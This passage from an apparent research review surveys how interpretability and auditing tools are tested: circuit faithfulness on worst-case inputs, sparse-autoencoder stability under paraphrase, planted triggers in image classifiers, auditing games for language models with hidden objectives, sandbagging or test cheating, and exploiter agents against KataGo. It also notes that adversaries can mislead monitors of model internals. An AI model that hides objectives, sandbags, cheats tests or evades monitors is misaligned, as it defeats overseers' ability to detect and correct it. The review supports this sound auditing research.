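M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible next token t. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. When the model gives one token a probability close to 1, D is roughly −ln C(t) for that token. In that case, a divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in two million.

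For each task, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacements, making a million pairs. This was harsher than the circuits' original tests, in which the replacement shared more of the original prompt. In the original indirect object test, for example, the prompt and its replacement mentioned the same place and object. So the researchers also ran a million pairs matched in the original way.

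| Circuit | Mean, any replacement | Maximum, any replacement | Mean, matched replacement | Maximum, matched replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The choice of replacement matters, since matching cut the mean divergence for the indirect object circuit by almost 90%. The unmatched test may seem unfair because it feeds the network a confusing mixture of two scenes. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of this circuit gives the place and the object no role, so changing them shouldn't matter. The matched results don't depend on that argument, and their worst-case divergence is still about 15 times the mean.

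In the worst unmatched pair, Sean gave a basketball to somebody after going to a house with Tiffany. The model correctly predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit's top prediction was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The list alone is weak evidence for this, because the dataset has only eight objects, four of the six pairs use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four of the ten all involve a basketball. The whole sample gives more support, because the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces there too. But it also did badly on some other objects, so the results show more clearly that the object matters than that romance does.

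The docstring circuit had a different weakness. Seven of its ten worst pairs used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often output "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain that word, so some part of the model outside the circuit must have carried that information.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. In all ten of its worst unmatched pairs, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Its errors came from the replacement year, which always ended in 01. Nearly all two-digit endings are allowed after such a year, but only a few are allowed after 1694, so the leftover activations spread probability over years that the original prompt rules out. An explanation of a model's internals can therefore hold up on its worst known inputs, at least for a narrow task.

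### How many samples are enough?

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many samples a tester needs to put a limit on a high percentile of the divergence. Suppose the tester draws n independent pairs and sorts their divergences from lowest to highest. To bound the true p-th percentile, written as a fraction such as 0.99, the tester takes a value slightly higher in the list, at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is at least as high as the true percentile unless k or more of the samples fall below that percentile. The number that fall below follows a binomial distribution, so

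P(the bound holds) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

To bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and ε = 0.005, a tester needs 1,049 samples, and the bound is the sixth-highest divergence in the list. For the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and ε = 0.0005, the tester needs 31,236 samples.

Like the rule of three, this formula requires independent samples. The million unmatched pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts and replacements, so Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 samples, though they say this understates the evidence. A limit on the 99th percentile also doesn't bound how bad the remaining 1% can be.

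Despite the title of their paper, they took the worst input from a random sample rather than searching for the worst one possible, so the divergence of 14.64 is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A search guided by gradients might find a much larger divergence, and so might testing objects outside the list of eight. For example, they ask what the circuit would do if Mary had secret plans to give somebody an atomic bomb.

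### Do circuits explain a model's mistakes?

The inputs that matter most when looking for hidden failures are those the model gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits on these inputs in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. The researchers checked how often a circuit made the same choice as the model, separately for the model's correct and wrong answers.

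With everything outside the circuit replaced by average activations, the published circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. On the remaining errors, the circuit gave the right name where the model had given the wrong one. Because errors are rare, the circuit still agreed with the model on nearly 99% of all prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.956. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

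Part of this gap may arise because a model's errors are often close calls that a small change could reverse. To test this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. Several gaps shrank on science questions, but a gap remained in every version of the indirect object test. One docstring circuit didn't show the gap at all, reproducing 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

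They also looked for what the published circuit had left out. Adding 63 combinations of an attention head and a prompt position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so its larger size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

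The additions let Zhang, Geng and colleagues trace some of the errors to the object in the sentence. Certain heads normally stop the model from copying the repeated name. Information about the object can change the output of those heads, and the model then copies the wrong name. The researchers took 137 errors that only the enlarged circuit reproduced and replaced the information about the object with information about a snack, which restored the right name in 107 of them. When they held the output of those heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. This supports the earlier suspicion that the object affects the answer, though it doesn't show which property of the object matters.

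Giving errors more weight in the search for a circuit helps only partly. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in one experiment, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but its agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

One possible reason is that a model solves different prompts in different ways. Rai and colleagues found circuits for several versions of the same task, with changes such as an extra person or a different sentence structure. They then compared the versions in pairs, testing each version's circuit on the other version. Both circuits worked in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in seven. One circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item, but only 0.27 on the eighth.

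They also showed that faithfulness can't reveal such a mixture. They built a single circuit from addition problems and prompts that ask which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, while the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Each task supplied half of the examples, but a mechanism that the model uses on one prompt in 10,000 would barely affect the average edge scores, so the search could easily leave it out.

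However, a model may use the same mechanism for unusual inputs as for common ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, some using rare tokens and others using common ones. The circuits contained different edges, but those found on rare tokens generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest of five models, the edges shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A difference in edges is therefore not evidence that the model treats rare inputs differently. To find out whether it does, a tester has to run each circuit on the other kind of input.

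Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look better than they are. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any part in the circuit, rather than only the selected edges. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a related problem with choosing between circuits of equal size that a search method has already produced. The better circuit sometimes had a lower faithfulness score than a worse one. In one set of such cases, choosing by faithfulness lowered performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

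### Do features survive a paraphrase?

Ladner and Althoff ran a similar test on autoencoders and transcoders. If a feature represents a concept, it should stay active when somebody rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. They used three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. A medium paraphrase replaces every content word before the word under study. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence.

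They compared the 20 most active features before and after by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. If 15 of the 20 features stay on the list, the overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. Most columns below give the average over a model's layers, and the last column gives the layer with the lowest overlap.

| Model and tool | Minor | Medium | Major | Major, worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
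| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
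| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops in feature overlap of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones. Both figures come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, where overlap fell to 0.27 and 0.05. Overlap was much higher with other tools. The GPT-2 transcoder, for example, had an average overlap of 0.54 under major paraphrases, which corresponds to keeping about 14 of the 20 top features. Still, every tool lost a substantial share of its top features under major paraphrases.

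For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that its paraphrases produced and defined a box around them, using the lowest and highest value of each number. They then used PGD, the step-by-step gradient attack, to search for the point in the box with the lowest overlap. The table's figures come from the points PGD found, which may not match any real paraphrase. For example, if one paraphrase gives the activations (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the box also contains (1, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. Real paraphrases could therefore preserve more features than the table suggests. The attack may also have missed a point in the box with even lower overlap.

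The paper's main example, "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", has the same limitation. For the word "culture" in Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features had biological labels, such as one about mould growth. The attack removed all four and left features with labels such as research methods and workplace accountability. A monitor that read only the labels might miss a request about growing a pathogen. But the attack used a point in the box, so the example doesn't show that replacing "someone" with "somebody" would cause this change.

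### Can a proof replace the average?

Ladner and Althoff also adapted the methods that certify image classifiers. For each layer, they looked for δ, the largest difference in any coordinate between the autoencoder's reconstruction and the true activations, anywhere in the box. For a transcoder, they compared its output with the MLP's. An attack gives a lower limit on δ, and a verification program gives an upper limit by calculating a set that must contain every possible error.

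For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verified limit was typically below 1. The limits were worse at later layers, and Ladner and Althoff consider some of those autoencoders too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation. The attacks also found larger errors at later layers, so the trend isn't due only to loose proofs.

They then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with an extra penalty on the size of the calculated error set, which cut the verified limit by about 90%. The average number of active features on ordinary inputs also fell from 74.4 to 13.9, so the more accurate autoencoder was easier to read.

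The guarantee was still weak after retraining. The median verified limit on the error was 50.5. In the median test sentence, the box extended at most 0.69 from its centre in any coordinate, so the limit was more than 70 times that distance. The true error may be much smaller, because verification programs often overestimate the worst case.

Ladner and Althoff also proved that some features stay in the top 20. Suppose a feature's score never falls below 5 anywhere in the box. If only 12 other features can reach 5, at most 12 can overtake it, so it stays in the top 20. After retraining, only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test. The test assumes that all the other features can reach their highest scores at once, even if no single point in the box allows that, so more features may be stable than it shows.

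These proofs cover one layer at a time. They would extend to the whole model only if each layer's possible outputs fit inside the box that the next layer's proof covers. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about five times too small. Even with a complete proof, a tester could miss a dangerous concept, because an autoencoder can reproduce activations accurately without having a feature for that concept.

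For image models, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar methods to circuits. Its search finds circuits that provably agree with the model across a continuous region of inputs, which is a much stronger guarantee than standard methods give. Such a proof would rule out the kind of disagreement that Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, but only for inputs inside the chosen region.

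### Did the explanation fail, or did the model change?

An accurate explanation should change when a paraphrase changes what the model computes, so a change in the active features doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. Ladner and Althoff found that 21% of minor paraphrases changed GPT-2's most likely next token, and they think the model's fragility could explain why so few features were provably stable after retraining. Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can also change the meaning of a sentence. For example, "rescue" can replace "save" in "save a child" but not in "save a file".

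This objection weakens the paraphrase results but doesn't invalidate them, because the other 79% of minor paraphrases left the most likely token unchanged. But a model can reach the same answer by a different computation, so an unchanged token doesn't prove that the features should have stayed the same. A better test would compare features only when the model's activations have hardly changed.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for changes to a single token that would alter an autoencoder's features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In most of their scenarios, they could change the features substantially without notably affecting the model's own activations. At least some of the instability therefore comes from the autoencoder rather than the model. The result also means that someone who wants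 to mislead a monitor can directly attack its reading of the model's internals.

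## Can a model's internals lead a tester to an unknown failure?

An incomplete explanation of a model can still help a tester if it suggests an input to try. The tester then runs the model on that input, so a wrong suggestion only wastes time.

Many interpretability tools can't suggest new inputs, because they describe how a model handles a dataset the tester already has. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is partly why such tools have rarely uncovered unknown bugs. Suppose a classifier labels any picture containing a fork as a cicada. If the tester's dataset has no forks, a tool that highlights the important parts of each image will never highlight one. If the dataset has forks, the tester could find the error more simply by reading the classifier's labels. The paper recommends *feature synthesis*, which constructs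 inputs from scratch to produce a chosen behaviour.

### From a strange patch to a testable prediction

The pixel attacks described earlier also construct inputs, but their changes usually look like noise, so a person learns little about what confuses the model. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, designed attacks whose changes people can describe. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and changed the generator's activations instead of the pixels.

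To find out what makes a classifier mistake bees for flies, their program has the generator produce a small square patch. It distorts the patch at random, pastes it at a random place in a photograph of a bee and runs the classifier. It then uses the gradient to adjust the generator's activations so that "fly" becomes more likely, and repeats the process with other photographs. In symbols, it looks for the change δ that minimises

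E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), fly) + R]

Here x is the photograph, t the distortion and l the location. A pastes the patch into the photograph, C is the classifier, L is its loss when "fly" is the target, and R is a penalty on noisy patterns. E averages over photographs, distortions and locations. Since the same patch δ has to work for all of them, it can't rely on the details of one image.

The patches that turned bees into flies contained coloured circles. This suggests that colourful balls near a bee lead the classifier to label it a fly, but a patch might also work through a pattern that people don't notice. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues therefore ran a *copy/paste test*, in which they pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

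The prediction could have failed, so its success is much better evidence than a plausible explanation of the patch. But it doesn't measure how often the classifier makes this mistake. For most of their copy/paste attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects and showed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the attack worked best. Few photographs will show a bee beside a traffic light, so the probability of failure in ordinary use could be tiny.

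A person had to notice the circles and think of a traffic light. Casper, Li and colleagues later automated that step with a program called SNAFUE. It compares the activations that synthetic patches produce in the classifier with those that natural images produce. It then tests the closest matches and keeps the ones that fool the classifier most.

### Can people recognise a planted trigger?

To measure how often such tools point to the right feature, researchers need failures whose causes they already know. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 such failures in a classifier with 1,000 labels by training it further on data that included some wrong labels. Four were triggered by small patches, such as a smiley emoji; four by styles that covered the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans; and four by natural objects, including the fork that made the classifier label a picture as a cicada.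 Each patch or style appeared in only one in 3,000 training images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by just 2.9 percentage points. The patches and styles caused the planted error 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural objects 31% to 43%.

The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that affect the label a model gives it. Even on images that already contained a trigger patch, few of the tools clearly outperformed a simple program that marks edges.

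They then tested nine synthesis tools, which received no images of the triggers. Each tool produced ten pictures per trigger, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The table gives the average share of people who chose correctly.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attack | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
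| Feature-level attack that retrains the generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Picture that most activates the output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixel-level patch attack | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Pictures that most activate inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR, a tool for finding planted triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Pictures from all nine tools | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

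Two other methods of visualizing neurons scored 12%, about the same as guessing. The feature-level attacks did well on natural objects but no better than chance on styles, probably because a small patch can't easily reproduce a texture that covers the whole image. TABOR scored highest on styles, and the researchers had adjusted it to change the whole image for those triggers.

Pictures of inner neurons were less useful than pictures of the output neuron, even though the researchers had chosen inner neurons that strongly affected the planted label. They suspect the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so a picture of any one neuron mostly shows something irrelevant.

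Finding an unknown failure would be harder than passing this test. The tools were given the wrong label to aim for, and the people knew that one of eight options was right. Casper, Li and colleagues also note that planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, which makes the triggers easier to find than natural bugs.

### Tokens that a model has barely seen

A tester can search a language model's weights directly for one kind of naturally occurring failure. A developer chooses the model's vocabulary of tokens by running a program on one collection of text, then trains the model on another. Some tokens are common in the first collection but almost absent from the second, which leaves them *under-trained*. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", makes some models behave erratically. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, set out to detect such tokens automatically.

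A language model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each token and adjusts it during training. If a token rarely appears in the training data, its embedding never acquires a useful meaning. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that such embeddings end up isolated from the others. A tester can therefore identify suspicious tokens from the embeddings alone, then check whether the model fails when prompted with each one. The tester doesn't need an example of the failure or a dataset of prompts. The method works because the vocabulary is finite and the tester knows what kind of fault to look for.

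*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes three other detectors of suspicious tokens. One groups tokens by their embeddings, another looks for unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers, and a third uses gradients to search for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about what comes next. But searching for under-trained tokens won't find every problem in a vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* also reports ethically concerning groups of tokens in a small Qwen model, and attributes them to text that appeared too often in training.

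### How small interferences add up

If researchers knew why small changes to an input can cause failures, they might be able to predict which changes will do so. One possible cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has two activations and has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

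A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read the strength of A, the network multiplies the activations by A's coordinates and adds the results. If the three features have strengths a, b and c, the reading is

a − 0.5b − 0.5c

Suppose A represents a stop sign and the network reports one whenever the reading is above 0.7. A clear sign with nothing else present has a = 1, so the reading is 1. If b rises to 0.4, the reading falls to 0.8 and the network still reports the sign. If c also rises to 0.4, the reading falls to 0.6 and the network misses the sign, even though a hasn't changed. This arrangement causes few errors on average as long as B and C rarely appear together, but an attacker can raise b and c at the same time.

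A real layer may have thousands of features with much smaller overlaps, but an attack can change many of them at once. The effects add up, as tiny pixel changes do in a linear classifier. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the unwanted activations pass to the next layer, where the attack can exploit interference again.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks really work this way. They built a network whose inputs belong to several groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network has to compress all the inputs into fewer numbers than there are classes. If vᵢ is the direction that represents input i, the best way to move the answer from class p to class q is to change each input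 in proportion to

vᵢ · (v_q − v_p)

So the best attack can change inputs that belong to neither class, because their directions overlap with v_q − v_p. PGD attacks, which use only gradients, closely matched the attack this formula predicts. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, about 0 for random ones) between the two was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had a separate dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs.

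The theory also helps explain why an attack on one model often works on another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and 18% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations between the inputs led the networks to similar arrangements, and 94% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then compressed the last layer of an image classifier into as few as two numbers. Stronger compression made the classifier easier to attack, even after they adjusted for its lower accuracy on ordinary images. Attacks on the compressed classifier pushed the original one in a similar direction, but not far enough to change its answers.

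Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made toy networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in. Autoencoders reconstructed the activations better in adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. These results fit the theory, but Gorton and Lewis say they can't tell how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

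Networks can also be vulnerable without superposition. Stevinson and colleagues studied a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represents the numbers using waves of a few frequencies, and these features don't overlap, but PGD could still make it fail. Because the researchers understood the calculation, they could also construct failing inputs directly from the waves, without gradients. For 0 + 0, this attack needed a change of size 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 0.97 for changing a single entry of the input. The failing inputs were blends of several numbers, however, and the network gave the right answer for every pair of actual whole numbers.

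Another objection is that Huang and colleagues (2022) found deep, narrow networks to be more robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size. If narrow layers need more superposition and superposition makes networks vulnerable, the deep, narrow networks should have been less robust. But two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features might have similar amounts of superposition, however many layers they have, and then the theory wouldn't imply that the deeper one is less robust. Measuring superposition exactly would require a complete list of a network's true features, which nobody has for a real network.

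### A blind search for a hidden objective

People in the image tests knew which wrong label they were trying to explain, but a tester of a language model may not know what kind of failure to look for. Researchers simulate this situation with an *auditing game*, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams tried to find a language model's objective. The model had been trained to give whatever answers it predicted reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would score highly. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and didn't find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes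 how sparse autoencoders helped teams, who inspected the active features for signs of the objective. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the game doesn't show how much of their success came from studying the model's internals.

A game also produces very little data, since a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which only one team of testers tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately doing badly on tests. Several methods that examine a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game. The researchers warn that this is weak evidence, because by then they knew which models were underperforming.

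### Do internal tools beat output-only tests?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it gave 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

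The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Similar tools reached 53.2% by having the target write the user's next message and 51.6% by having it continue an answer the tool had begun. All three are output-only methods, and *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also counts such methods as black-box, though ordinary chat products may not offer them.

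Internal tools raised the investigator's success rate on some models and lowered it on others. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had received the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on average. One tool, which adjusts activations to make the target more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. With this tool, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

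Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where a model criticised proposals to regulate AI. The investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder. Features about AI governance led the investigator to ask about specific policies. Two output-only tools did better, each succeeding in 15 runs. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Even with a relevant feature, the investigator still has to work out which behaviour would explain it.

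*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes another use of internal access, adding a small set of weights trained to make a model report what it has learned. The method scored 59% on AuditBench, barely above the best output-only result from Sheshadri and colleagues.

A tool for examining a model's internals can also appear useful only because the tester hasn't asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. A rule might depend on three of the ten facts in a description of a car. Some models were also trained to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest weren't trained to explain themselves. An AI tester saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions.

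| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (uses gradients) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

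When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only the gradient methods gave a consistent advantage. In the models that judged cars, Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but no more than about 2% in the autoencoder scores. The autoencoders mostly failed to show which facts the model was using to decide.

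Even the gradient advantage was modest. A simple program scored between 76.3% and 78.5% without access to the model's internals. It knew the general form of the rules and took a vote among those that fitted the ten decisions. The rules also gave each answer roughly half the time, so *Pando* measures how well a tester can predict common behaviour, not how well they can find rare failures.

Output-only tests can find some uncommon failures when the inputs are simple. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes flaws planted in models that predict patient outcomes, including eight that reversed the effect of a patient characteristic, such as age or drowsiness. Using queries alone, the language model found seven of the eight in all three attempts, including one that affected only 1% of patients. It always missed the eighth, which affected 18% of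 patients but changed their predictions the least. How much a flaw changes the output can therefore matter more for detection than how many inputs it affects, at least when a tester can vary one characteristic at a time.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Nobody planted the confusion between bees and flies or the faulty tokens, so these cases show that internal methods can lead testers to natural failures. They can't show how often the methods succeed, because nobody knows how many natural failures the methods missed. Testers can calculate a success rate on planted failures, but that rate is useful only if natural failures are about as hard to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also tests interpretability tools, says it remains unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

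Szablewski and colleagues tested how much it matters which method is used to plant a behavior. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions, and adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then ran several internal tools on the models, including an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

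Averaged over all the training methods, the oracle's output led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time. One method tried to imitate how a quirk might arise naturally by mixing examples of it into a stage of the model's original training. For those models, the success rate was only 10.8%. It was 16.3% for new models that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of another model that already had it. Some benchmarks may therefore make internal tools look much better than they would be against natural failures. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the size of the gap could differ for larger models or more serious failures.

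A planted failure can also be harder to find than its designers intended if the model rarely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only seven passed. When a tool finds nothing in a model that fails this check, the cause may be the model rather than the tool. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that earlier studies usually measured how often a planted behaviour appeared, but seldom checked whether the model's general abilities and activations had stayed normal. Unusual activations could give an internal tool a clue that a natural failure wouldn't.

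In experiments by Szablewski and colleagues, the best results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of a version without the quirk. A tester looking for a failure that arose naturally often has no such version.

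## What do exploiter agents find in game-playing AI, and does training remove it?

An *exploiter* is an agent that researchers train only to beat one fixed opponent, the *victim*. In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker chooses one input and checks one answer. In a game, the victim's moves help determine the next position, so an exploiter has to steer the victim over many moves into a position where it fails. Failures in games are easy to recognise because the exploiter can only make legal moves and the final score shows who won.

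### Best responses and exploitability

Let u(σ, π) be the average score of strategy σ against strategy π, in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A *best response* to π is a strategy σ that makes this score as high as possible. The *exploitability* of π is the amount by which a best response exceeds v, the average score when both sides play perfectly:

exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v, taking the maximum over all strategies σ

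In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, v is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. A player who chooses each gesture a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. A player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% has an exploitability of 0.3, because the best response is paper, which scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. This player still breaks even against opponents who choose at random, so a test against such opponents would never show the weakness.

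Many game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before but is just as exploitable. The game is *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

Self-play can leave an agent exploitable even in a game like Go, because the agent gets little practice in positions that its copies never bring about. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy, but practical training only approximates them. Another reason to expect fewer weaknesses in Go was a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real games become more transitive as players improve.

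Nobody can compute an exact best response in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any exploiter gives a lower bound on its victim's exploitability. When both sides play each colour equally often, v is 0. If an exploiter then wins 97.3% of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

### Exploiters before Go

Gleave and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained exploiters against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. The exploiters won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. But the robots played below human level, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill.

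In the same year, DeepMind used two kinds of exploiter to train AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II. A *main exploiter* played against the main agents, the ones DeepMind wanted to improve, to find their weaknesses. A *league exploiter* played against past versions of every agent in the training league to find strategies that none of them could handle. The main agents then trained against what both had found. This makes training less likely to cycle through the same strategies, but it doesn't show how the finished agent would do against a newly trained exploiter.

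### Training an exploiter against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether game-playing AIs still have exploitable weaknesses at a superhuman level. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches ahead, and each *visit* adds one position to its search. They estimate that the network without search plays like a weak professional, and that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move.

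Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a much smaller one, the exploiter, against it. The exploiter learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It had grey-box access, so it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights. Because the exploiter started from random weights, it would have lost almost every game against the full program. The researchers therefore began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the exploiter won often enough. Once it reached the strongest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits.

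The exploiter also searches ahead, but it models its opponent differently. On its own turns, it explores the move c with the highest value of

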